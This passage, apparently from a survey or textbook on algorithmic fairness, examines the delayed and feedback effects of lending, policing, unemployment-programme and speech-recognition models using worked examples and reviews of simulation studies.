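In the model, refusal is harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused credit application can lower a score slightly, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Many later simulations use the same assumption, including *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), in which a refused applicant's credit score stays the same. The assumption would be much less plausible in medicine, because an untreated patient may get worse.

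If refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points in the lending example, the ranking of the policies would reverse. Profit maximisation would lower A's mean by 9 points, because 60% of the group would lose 50 points each. Demographic parity would still lower it by 1.5 points, because the bank would refuse nobody. The two policies are equally good for A when refusal lowers a score by 37.5 points, the average loss for a risky borrower who accepts a loan. Liu and colleagues show that, when refusal lowers scores, their results hold only if profit maximisation still does not lower the group's mean.

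In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether a fairer policy could also be better for the lender. Their bank gives a weight between 0 and 1 to fairness, defined as a low refusal rate for the group refused more often. They used the same credit data, with applicants gaining 75 points for repaying, losing 150 for defaulting and losing 50 for being refused. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight would have made the bank or the worse-off group better off in the next round without making the other worse off. At a weight of 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants did not change.

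The bank benefits because an applicant just below its cutoff costs it almost nothing to accept. If that person repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer next time. The range of poor choices extended to 0.27 when repayment added 150 points, but only to 0.09 when it added 37.5. The definition of fairness also mattered. When Valdrighi and colleagues had the bank close the gap in refusal rates, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. The bank then did best in the next round by giving fairness no weight.

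The fairness measure used by Valdrighi and colleagues counts only refusals, so a loan that ends in default appears to benefit the borrower until the lower score leads to a refusal. They also show that a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are doing worse, so higher accuracy after deployment is not evidence that the people judged are better off. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, and only after a default, lending to more Black applicants lowered their average chance of repaying. The bank's predictions were more accurate in the next round because borrowers who had defaulted were easier to identify as bad risks.

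The model also assumes that someone knows Δ(x), the effect of a loan at each score. In the example, a small error in Δ(x) would change the conclusion about demographic parity. If a default lowered a score by 140 points instead of 150, A's mean would rise by 1.9 points instead of falling by 1.5. A forecast this close to zero can't show whether a policy is harmful.

Finally, the model covers only one round and gives only average results. Liu and colleagues justify using one round by arguing that institutions usually review a system after a known period, and that economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. Other researchers simulate many rounds. Even in one round, some people can lose while the group's average rises. When the profit-maximising bank raises A's mean by 21 points, 4% of the group still default and lose 150 points each.

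### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the lending model, a loan changes a person's score, but the link between scores and repayment stays the same. In practice, acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. A bank that charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk makes them more likely to default. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies this as an outcome feedback loop, because the decision affects the outcome before anyone observes it. Sometimes the purpose is to change the outcome, as when schools predict which students may fail to graduate in order to help them.

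Perdomo and colleagues named the problem "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the research since then. The central idea in this research is a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from using each possible model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would produce the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use. Both definitions concern only the model's errors, so neither protects any group. For example, a bank could have a stable model while harming its borrowers with high interest rates that cause the defaults it predicted.

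Performative effects can also break a fairness criterion that a model met in training. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* explains this by splitting the outcome rate into two parts. Among people with the same characteristics, let d be the share who receive a loan, m₀ the share who would have the outcome without one and m₁ the share who would have it with one. Then

outcome rate = (1 − d) × m₀ + d × m₁

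If staff respond to a new score by giving out more or fewer loans, d changes and so does the outcome rate, even if the applicants are the same. This is a concept shift, so true-positive rates, false-positive rates and the share of correct predictions can change too. If they change by different amounts in two groups, a gap opens between them.

The paper illustrates this with a score that predicts who will become a homeowner. Among low-income applicants, 30% would buy a home without a loan and 81% would with one. Lenders at first approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, so 45% of them become homeowners. The score predicts that low-income applicants will not buy homes, which is correct for 55% of them in each group. Suppose the lenders then try to help the poorer group by approving 90% of its low-income applicants. In that group, 76% of low-income applicants would then become homeowners,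 and the same prediction would be correct for only 24%. An assessor would find a new gap of 31 percentage points between the groups in the accuracy of negative predictions, even though the policy that caused it helped the poorer group.

Demographic parity still holds after a concept shift, but it can break later if the decisions change people's characteristics, as loans change credit scores.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* recommends comparing predictions with counterfactual outcomes, such as whether each applicant would have bought a home without a loan. A criterion defined this way still holds no matter how lenders change their approvals, as long as the applicants stay the same. But nobody can observe what an approved applicant would have done without the loan, so an assessor must estimate it, and a poor estimate could hide a real gap.

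Performative effects could also make some fairness criteria easier to reconcile. The proofs that these criteria conflict take the groups' base rates as given, but an institution may be able to change those rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a proposal by Somerstep and colleagues to steer a population towards a state in which the groups no longer differ in the relevant ways. It notes that this relies on treating groups differently along the way, which needs its own justification.

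### Choosing decisions by their effects

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could help a disadvantaged group directly, by maximising Δμ for group A while limiting how much profit it gives up. The best policy is then to lend up to the peak of A's outcome curve, or as far towards it as the limit allows. In the version of the example where the riskier 60% of A have a 75% chance of repaying, lending to all of them would cost the bank 3.3 units per 100 applicants. If the limit were half that amount, the bank could lend to half of them and raise A's mean by 26.6 points. Group B would keep all its loans, but the bank would need a reliable estimate of Δ(x).

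In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) estimated such effects from Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. Of these people, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. They simulated an employment office that uses predicted risk to decide who gets priority for training and other programmes. When the risk scores had to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, the gender gap in long-term unemployment was larger than with unconstrained scores. The constraints lowered women's risk scores relative to men's, so women got fewer places in effective programmes.

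To forecast a new policy's effects, Zezulka and Genin take the past unemployment rate for each type of person in each programme and weight it by how often the new policy would send such people there. The forecast is correct only if several conditions hold. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the outcome. The new policy must not send people to programmes that similar people never attended before. The programmes must stay as effective as before, and the mix of people who become unemployed must not change in response to the policy.

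The estimates also show why predicted risk is a poor guide to who will benefit. Vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by about 2 to 3 points. Zezulka and Genin therefore favour assigning people by the estimated effect of each programme, which in their simulation could lower both overall unemployment and the gender gap. This result is a best case because the simulation assumes that caseworkers follow the estimates.

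*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) adds a safeguard against mistaken estimates. Its algorithm, ELF, trains a new model and releases it only if past data show at a chosen confidence level that each protected group will do at least as well as a set standard. The standard might be the group's average savings rate two years after applying for a loan under the old model. If the data are insufficient, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

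ELF trains the model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The test reweights past cases to estimate what would have happened under the new model. If the old model approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 60%, each approved applicant of that kind counts three times and each refused one counts half. From the reweighted results, ELF calculates a cautious estimate of the group's average outcome and compares it with the standard. With a 10% tolerance for error, the chance of releasing a model that fails the standard for a given group is at most 10%.

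Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people in US foster care, where a model predicted who would find a full-time job. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that failed the standard for Black or white youths, while conventional fairness algorithms always failed it for at least one of the two groups. ELF returned no model when it had fewer than 1,000 training cases, but with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. Its accuracy with 1,000 cases was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods.

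The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers invented the delayed impact, using a formula in which a positive prediction always improves a person's later outcome. A model therefore meets the standard whenever it makes at least as many positive predictions for each race as the old model did. The conventional algorithms had no instruction to meet that standard. The test also leaves out the case that makes delayed impact difficult, in which a favourable decision, such as a loan, harms the person who receives it.

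ELF's data requirements would be hard for most institutions to meet. For every past case, they need the person's characteristics and group, the old model's prediction, the probability with which it made that prediction, and the later effect on the person. The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since they collected the data, but if an effect takes two years to appear, the decisions in the data are at least two years old. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed score has no records of how loans would have affected those applicants, and reweighting the existing data can't fill that gap. The lender would have to approve some of them at random, knowing that many might default.

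## Feedback through records and participation

A decision system shapes the data that its later versions learn from. Police discover crime where they patrol, lenders learn about repayment only from people they lend to, and the makers of a speech recogniser get data only from people who keep using it. An error can therefore sustain itself, and an assessor who relies on the same data may not notice it.

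### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used one such program, PredPol, to look for drug crime. In the simulation, PredPol repeatedly sent patrols back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true crime rates. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

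The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random and send their only patrol to the area of that colour. They then return the ball, adding another of the same colour if the patrol discovers a crime. The area with more recorded crimes is therefore more likely to get the patrol, and only the patrolled area can gain a record that day.

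Let p be A's share of the N records, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chance that a patrol in each area records a crime. With probability pλ_A, the day adds a record in A, which raises A's share by (1 − p)/(N + 1). With probability (1 − p)λ_B, it adds a record in B, which lowers A's share by p/(N + 1). The expected change in A's share is then

p(1 − p)(λ_A − λ_B)/(N + 1)

If both areas have the same crime rate, the expected change is zero whatever the value of p. If A has 600 of the 1,000 records because police used to patrol it more heavily, it will continue to get about 60% of the patrols, because it supplies about 60% of the new records. An assessor who compared patrols with recorded crime would find them in proportion. Chance has more effect on A's share when there are fewer records at the start. If each area starts with a single record, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from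 0 to 100%.

If the crime rates differ, patrols always drift toward the area with more crime until it gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of recording a crime is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B, but in the long run under the urn model B gets them all.

With such a small difference, B would take an extremely long time to dominate the records, because the shares change more slowly as records accumulate. If the two areas started with equal records and luck played no part, B's total would have to reach about 31 billion times its starting size before B had 90% of the records. With chances of 10% and 20%, 81 times would be enough. When the true difference is small, the more practical problem is that nothing corrects an unequal start.

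The feedback loop runs faster if old records expire, because N then stays small. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its estimated drug use, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Their correction discards some records of discovered crimes before they reach the software. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the police keep the record with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and vice versa. If A gets 90% of the patrols, they keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. The kept records from the two areas are then in the ratio λ_A to λ_B on average, so B's share in the example settles at the correct 52%. Police could also keep every record but give less weight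 to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey statisticians do with over-sampled groups. In simulations of PredPol's own formula, discarding records brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, but they remained noisy.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the patrol went. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first Oakland neighbourhood's share under the model is about 60%, much closer to the correct 56.7%. But this assumes that residents report crime, and patrols discover it, in proportion to the true rate everywhere. If officers record minor offences more readily in one area, the correction preserves that bias.

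### How closely the urn resembles real policing

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two objections from developers of these systems. The first is that the simulations use the wrong data. PredPol has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, say their crime data come from victims' reports. The second is that patrols deter crime, so sending more of them does not necessarily produce more records.

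Victims' reports have biases of their own. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which asks whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. They removed crimes at each district's rate of non-reporting and trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest. Predicted hot spots moved from districts with much crime but little reporting to districts where victims reported more. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), makes the same point about victims' reports in reply to the developers. Unequal reporting alone produces a steady error rather than a feedback loop. The error grows only if patrols or their absence change how often people report.

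In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, argues that the error can also make predicted risk either too low or too high. On this account, officers biased against a group will tend to play down crimes against its members, which lowers the predicted risk in the group's neighbourhoods, and to exaggerate crimes by them, which raises it. The same neighbourhood could therefore get too few patrols against burglary and too many against drugs.

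*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best evidence on deterrence. It studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. Each shift, officers received a map of the 500-foot squares with the highest predicted risk. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglary to the crimes used in the predictions, which changed the squares on the map. PredPol kept calculating the old squares but didn't show them to officers, so Jabri could compare places of similar risk with and without the extra patrols.

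Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. The effect of patrols on later predictions therefore depends on which crimes the software uses. If it uses serious crimes, patrols lower the later predictions for a place, so the feedback loop tends to correct itself. Patrols would probably raise those predictions if the software used traffic offences. Arrests became more racially unequal even though this system used only serious crimes. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people, and arrests in traffic incidents appeared to rise among Black people.

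*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no such change. Three police divisions alternated at random between maps drawn by the algorithm and by human analysts. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on days when the algorithm's maps were used, but so did crime there, and arrests per crime were unchanged or lower.

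The trial was a poor test for a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same division, so any gradual distortion of its crime records could have affected both. The analysts' maps used for comparison may also have been biased already. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to predictions based on reported burglary and car crime, and warn that software using arrests or discretionary offences might do worse.

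Other field data show how strongly arrest records depend on where police go. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities over ten months of 2017. Officers spent more time in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and income, homicides and other local characteristics explained less than a third of the difference. In the six cities with suitable arrest data, police presence statistically accounted for 57% of the higher arrest rate in these neighbourhoods. Software trained on arrests would therefore partly learn where officers had been. But the study covers police presence in general, so it can't show whether prediction software made the pattern worse.

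Whether software makes things worse also depends on what it replaces. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued for comparing it with what police already do, such as a sergeant sending extra officers to places thought to be crime-prone. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for Baltimore. It simulates 300 days of PredPol and of hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending patrols where recorded crime is densest, under eight combinations of staffing, crime type and reporting.

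Both approaches produced feedback loops. Averaged over the period, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in patrols between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But the ranking changed over time. On the first day PredPol detected the most crime in four settings, while on the last day a hot-spot method using a year of records did best in six. In some settings, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland.

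Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster and might be worse over a longer period. Their results are more mixed, since by one measure of racial bias a hot-spot method using only the past month's records changed fastest in five of the eight settings. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, because it replays real crime records whatever the patrols do, and unequal reporting, because it gives every crime the same 40% chance of being reported.

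Many early predictive policing programmes have since ended or changed, according to the National Academies workshop, but crime prediction is now a common part of everyday police systems. The field studies support separate links in the feedback loop, but none follows a system long enough to show predictions, patrols and records reinforcing one another.

### Outcomes that nobody records

The same problem is more complete for lenders. Police may still hear from a resident about a crime that no patrol saw, but because of selective labels, a lender's own records never show which refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 2,000 people from each group apply, and 1,200 in each would repay.

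| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 1,080 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 120 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 480 | 120 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 720 | 680 |

The lender approves 60% of the people in A who would repay and 90% of those in B, a gap of 30 percentage points. But it can see only the first two rows. In both groups, 90% of approved applicants repaid. Everyone known to have repaid was approved, so a true-positive rate calculated from the lender's records is 100% for both groups, no matter how many years of records are used.

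Ensign and colleagues point out that employers likewise learn about job performance only for the people they hire, and that reoffending is known only for prisoners who are released. If a court wrongly detains a defendant who would not have reoffended, no later outcome reveals the mistake.

Random approvals can reveal the missing outcomes. If the lender approved a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse, it would lend to 120 more people in A and 80 more in B. On average, 48 and 12 of them would repay. Multiplying these numbers by ten gives the 480 and 120 wrongful refusals in the table, and so the true gap of 30 points. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% range of about 55% to 66% for A's true-positive rate. Random approval would also be expensive for the lender and harmful to borrowers, because 140 of the 200 extra loans would end in default.

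The lender could reduce the cost by approving more people just below its cutoff and fewer far below it, as long as it recorded each person's chance of approval and weighted the results accordingly. It would still have no repayment data on anyone who had no chance of approval.

Outside data are cheaper but require stronger assumptions. Credit bureau records might show that 300 of the 1,200 refused applicants in A borrowed elsewhere and that 180 of them repaid. If the assessor assumed that the other 900 would have repaid at the same rate, the estimate of wrongful refusals would be 720 instead of 480. But other lenders probably chose the safer applicants and may have offered different terms. Without an assumption about those 900 people, A's true-positive rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The whole range is below B's rate of 90%, so the assessor could establish that a gap exists without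 knowing its size.

For crime records, the equivalent outside source is a survey of victims. These surveys are seldom detailed enough to correct predictions within a city. Akpinar and colleagues note that the US survey covers about 95,000 households, but its published results cover only the whole country and urban, suburban and rural areas. Bogotá's survey covers 19 districts, with roughly 500 respondents in each, and only the victims among them can say whether they reported a crime.

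### Users who leave

Data can also become unrepresentative because people stop using a system that works badly for them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this for products such as speech recognition that are retrained on their users' data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, and a small group has little influence on that average, so the model tends to serve the group worse. Some of the group's members then leave, the next version is trained on less data from the group, and its errors for the remaining members rise.

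Let n be the expected number of users from a group, R the group's average loss, ν(R) the share of users who stay, and b the number who join in each round. Then

next round's n = n × ν(R) + b

If R stays the same, the group settles at b/(1 − ν) users. Suppose that every month 1,000 people join from each of two groups, A and B, and the share of each group's users who leave equals that group's error rate. With an error rate of 10%, both groups settle at 10,000 users. With error rates of 20% for A and 8% for B, they settle at 5,000 and 12,500, and A's share of the training data falls from half to 29%.

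Even a model that starts out equally good for both groups may not stay that way. If A happens to lose a few users, retraining shifts the model slightly towards B, and more of A may leave as a result. The balance is stable if such a shortfall shrinks from one round to the next. For k groups of equal size and equal loss, the stability condition that Hashimoto and colleagues derive amounts to saying that each round multiplies the shortfall by

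ν + s × M/k

Here s is how much retention falls per unit of extra loss, and M is how strongly a change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses. If the result exceeds 1, the balance is unstable. M is large when improving the model for one group makes it much worse for another.

One of their examples is a model that must give everyone the same number, although the right answer is −1 for group A and 1 for group B. With squared-error loss and groups of equal size, the model predicts 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If the share who stay is e^(−R), then ν and s are both 0.368 and M is 4, so the shortfall is multiplied by 0.368 + 0.368 × 4/2 ≈ 1.10 each round, and the model ends up serving mainly one group.

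The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. The developer chooses the size of the smallest group to protect, say 20% of users. That size limits how far the data can be reweighted, and training minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting within the limit could produce. In practice, the method ignores people whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the square of the excess for everyone else. It does not require anyone's group membership, which many online services don't collect. The method puts an upper bound on the loss of every group that makes up at least 20% of users. If that bound is low enough, and enough new users keep joining from each group, no group's share falls below 20%.

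In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training usually made the model much less accurate for one of them after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept its accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text prediction with 1,000 participants recruited online. They trained models on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in different proportions. Each participant retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one model, then rated the model and said whether they would keep using it. For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for standard American English. If those retention rates held and the same number of people joined under either training method, worst-case training would double the long-run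 number of African-American English users.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, and the researchers simulated the later rounds because a live test would have cost too much. Participants typed assigned tweets, so they did not necessarily speak the dialect themselves. The results support the first step of the feedback loop, in which poor service makes people want to leave, but not the further decline after retraining.

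Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Noisy or malicious data can also cause high losses, and worst-case training would give that data extra weight.

Departures also distort later measurements. Suppose a speech recogniser has an error rate of 30% for half of a group's 10,000 users and 6% for the other half, an average of 18%. If 4,000 of the users with the higher error rate leave, the average for the remaining 6,000 is 10%. The group's error rate has nearly halved, although the product has not improved for anyone. An assessor could detect this by testing each version on the same fixed sample of speakers and by counting departures in each group.

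### Policies that keep groups participating

Worst-case training limits a group's loss but sets no target for participation. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) makes participation the fairness criterion. It measures how much the share of potential users who participate varies between groups, and looks for the policy that minimizes total loss while keeping this variation below a chosen limit.

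Ordinary retraining can fail at this because it treats the current users as fixed. A change that suits them may drive others away, which can increase both the total loss and the difference in participation. The proposed algorithm instead makes small changes to the policy and observes how participation responds, much as companies compare two versions of a website. While the inequality in participation exceeds a set limit, each step must reduce it. Once the inequality is within the limit, the algorithm focuses on reducing the loss. Raab and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, the algorithm reaches a policy that meets the limit and that no small change could improve. They tested it in simulations based on US census data and film preferences.

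The proof assumes that people respond only to their group's current loss, and that the company can offer the same quality of service regardless of who takes part. The second assumption excludes the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, in which a shrinking group supplies too little data for the model to serve it well. A real service might have to collect new data on a group it had neglected for years before any policy could win that group back. The limit also applies only to differences between groups, so a company could meet it by serving the larger group worse until enough of its members left.

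## Group outcomes over many rounds of decisions

Liu and colleagues showed that one round of lending can lower a group's average credit score. That loss may fade, persist or grow over later rounds, because each round changes who qualifies for the next. Researchers calculate or simulate the effects of many rounds to find out which will happen.

### How to build a multi-round assessment

Suppose the same people apply for a loan every year, and each has either a good or a poor credit record. At first, 30% of group A and 70% of group B have good records. The lender approves everyone with a good record and a share *a* of those with a poor one. Borrowers with good records repay 90% of the time, and borrowers with poor records 60%. Anyone who repays has a good record the next year, and anyone who defaults has a poor one. Refused applicants keep their poor records. If g is the share of a group with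 good records, then on average

next year's g = 0.9 × g + 0.6 × a × (1 − g)

| Share of poor records approved | Group | Good records at start | After five years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 30% | 34% | 37.5% |
| 10% | B | 70% | 51% | 37.5% |
| 50% | A | 30% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | B | 70% | 75% | 75% |

This small model has all the parts of a multi-round assessment. The state is the mix of credit records, the decision is whom to approve, and the transition rule is the formula above. The assessor also chooses a horizon, such as five years, and a quantity to track for each group, here the share with good records. The horizon matters because the two policies leave gaps of 17 and 3 points after five years but no gap in the long run.

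Researchers usually write such a model as a Markov decision process, as Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, do. At time t the state is s_t, and the decision-maker takes an action a_t according to a policy π(a | s), the chance of each action in each state. The transition rule P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Each step also brings a reward r_t, such as profit. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

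V = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In the example, the starting gap does not affect the long-run outcome. A theorem used in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) explains why. If people can eventually get from any state to any other, and do not move in a fixed cycle, the share of people in each state settles at the same values whatever the starting shares were. But the groups settle at the same values only if they follow the same transition rule. If borrowers in A with poor records repaid only 40% of the time, under the 50% policy A would settle at 67% good records and B at 75%.

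### Three long-term criteria

Return parity requires both groups to receive the same total reward over the whole period, for example the same number of loans per person. It permits bad years if later ones make up for them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loan in five years counts 59% as much as one today, so a group that the lender refuses at first must eventually get more loans than the other. Hu and colleagues object that equal rewards can leave the underlying inequality in place. A bank could equalise loans by using a different cutoff for each group, while the gap in credit scores stayed just as wide.

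They therefore define long-term fairness as equal distributions of features, such as credit scores, once the system has run for a long time. This definition doesn't restrict how the system reaches that state or how well off people are in it. Both policies in the table satisfy it, although one leaves half as many people with good records as the other and makes group B much worse off than at the start. Rateike and colleagues add that equal credit scores may not bring equal chances of repaying or equal access to credit.

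*Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a criterion for the people a model refuses. It requires that the same share of refused people in each group could reach the cutoff with a limited effort, δ:

P(can reach the cutoff with effort of at most δ | refused, group A) = P(can reach the cutoff with effort of at most δ | refused, group B)

Only changes that improve a person's real qualifications, such as earning more, count as effort. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender refuses 600 in A and 300 in B. In each group, 150 of the refused applicants could reach the cutoff by raising their scores by 40 points. That is 25% of those refused in A and 50% in B, so the model fails equal improvability. It satisfies an older criterion, bounded effort, which uses the share of all applicants, because that share is 15% in both groups. The bounded-effort share is the refusal rate times the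 equal-improvability share, so a model that satisfies any two of demographic parity (equal refusal rates), bounded effort and equal improvability also satisfies the third.

Equal improvability permits a lender to refuse 60% of one group and 10% of the other, as long as the same share of refused applicants in each group could qualify with limited effort. It also measures effort the same way for everyone, although raising a score by 40 points may be harder for people with irregular incomes.

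An assessor also has to decide when a fairness criterion should hold. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes fairness at the end of a process, at regular intervals and at every step. A lender that favoured one group for five years and the other for the next five could pass a check after ten years but fail every earlier one.

### Lending simulations

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020), the founding simulation study, followed simulated loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention over many steps. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the lending case and the software that Google released with the study. The lending simulation extends Liu and colleagues' one-round model to many rounds, in which the same people can apply again. One simulated bank maximises profit, while another also equalises true-positive rates at each step.

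Equalising the rates at each step did not equalise them over the whole simulation, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a lender over two years. According to the summary in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the bank that equalised the rates at each step also harmed the disadvantaged group's long-term outcomes, while the profit-maximising bank did not.

FairSense (She et al.) varied the settings of the same lending model to see which mattered most. It simulated 768 combinations of the bank's objective, the cost the bank assigned to a default, and the size and randomness of score changes, and measured how far the demographic parity gap rose above its starting value. The choice between maximising profit and equalising true-positive rates accounted for 76.5% of the variation in that rise, and the gap rose less when the bank maximised profit. The number of points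 a borrower lost for a default accounted for 1.4%.

These percentages depend on the ranges tested. The loss for a default varied only from 16 to 40 points, and a wider range could have given it a larger share. The measure also leaves out the size of the initial gap, so a bank whose gap stays at 30 points scores better than one whose gap grows from 2 points to 7. The result is therefore weak evidence that profit maximisation leads to more equal lending.

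FairSense was more useful in the policing case. Across 105 combinations of settings, the chance that police discover crimes outside the predicted hot spots accounted for 69% of the variation in how unevenly patrols became distributed. Patrols were more even when police discovered more crimes elsewhere, as the urn model predicts. In a third case, a score for the risk of opioid misuse, the choice between two types of model accounted for about 97% of the variation in how much the gap between men's and women's average scores grew. A developer with limited time could start with that choice, if the simulated patients respond to their scores roughly as real patients do.

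Palit and colleagues reached a different conclusion about profit maximisation. Their simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on US census records, and the men start out wealthier. Each person has a fixed loan size and a fixed chance of default that the lender cannot see. Repaying a loan increases the borrower's wealth. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The simulated lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each and then operated for 3,000 more.

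The researchers compared rules based on true-positive rates with rules based on average wealth. For each measure, one rule gave the lender a bonus for raising the two groups' total, another gave a bonus for raising the worse-off group's figure, and a third penalized the gap between the groups. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Lender's objective, besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
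|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Smaller gap in true-positive rates | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Higher true-positive rate for the worse-off group | 6.7 | 208 | 1.2 |
| Higher total of true-positive rates | 6.8 | 535 | 1.8 |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Higher wealth for the worse-off group | 1.3 | 3,082 | 0.1 |
| Higher total of wealth | 4.7 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

The penalty for unequal true-positive rates achieved little because the lender met the equal-rate criterion early. The penalty then no longer applied, and the lender behaved almost as if it were maximizing profit alone. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. By the end, only 1.8% of women received a loan in each episode. The lender still met the criterion, but among a shrinking pool of female applicants. The penalty for unequal wealth remained effective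 because the wealth gap tended to reopen. That penalty cost the lender about a third of its maximum profit.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equality requires rules based on outcomes instead of decisions, but their results support only one of their three wealth-based rules. The other two left larger gaps than any rule based on true-positive rates, and under them women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's.

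The average gap of 208 in the third row is also misleading. Its standard deviation across the ten runs is 1,329, but ten positive numbers with an average of 208 cannot have a standard deviation above about 660. Some runs must therefore have ended with men ahead and others with women ahead, and the gap in a typical run was much larger than 208.

In Eutopia, borrowers lose nothing by defaulting, so lending to almost everyone, as the successful rule does, cannot make anyone poorer. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, defaults lower credit scores. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree about profit maximisation. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) likewise shows mathematically that the same fairness constraint can have opposite long-run effects, depending on how people respond to decisions.

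### How equal groups drift apart

The lending simulations begin with unequal groups. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, instead ask whether identical groups stay equal under a fair rule. In each generation of their model, some people are "high types", who are likely to succeed. A college has places for a share α of the population. It admits high types first and treats equally qualified people from both groups alike, so equal opportunity always holds. Each person who attends becomes a high type with probability p. A high type who is not admitted remains a high type with a lower probability, and a low type who is not admitted remains a low type. The next generation inherits these types.

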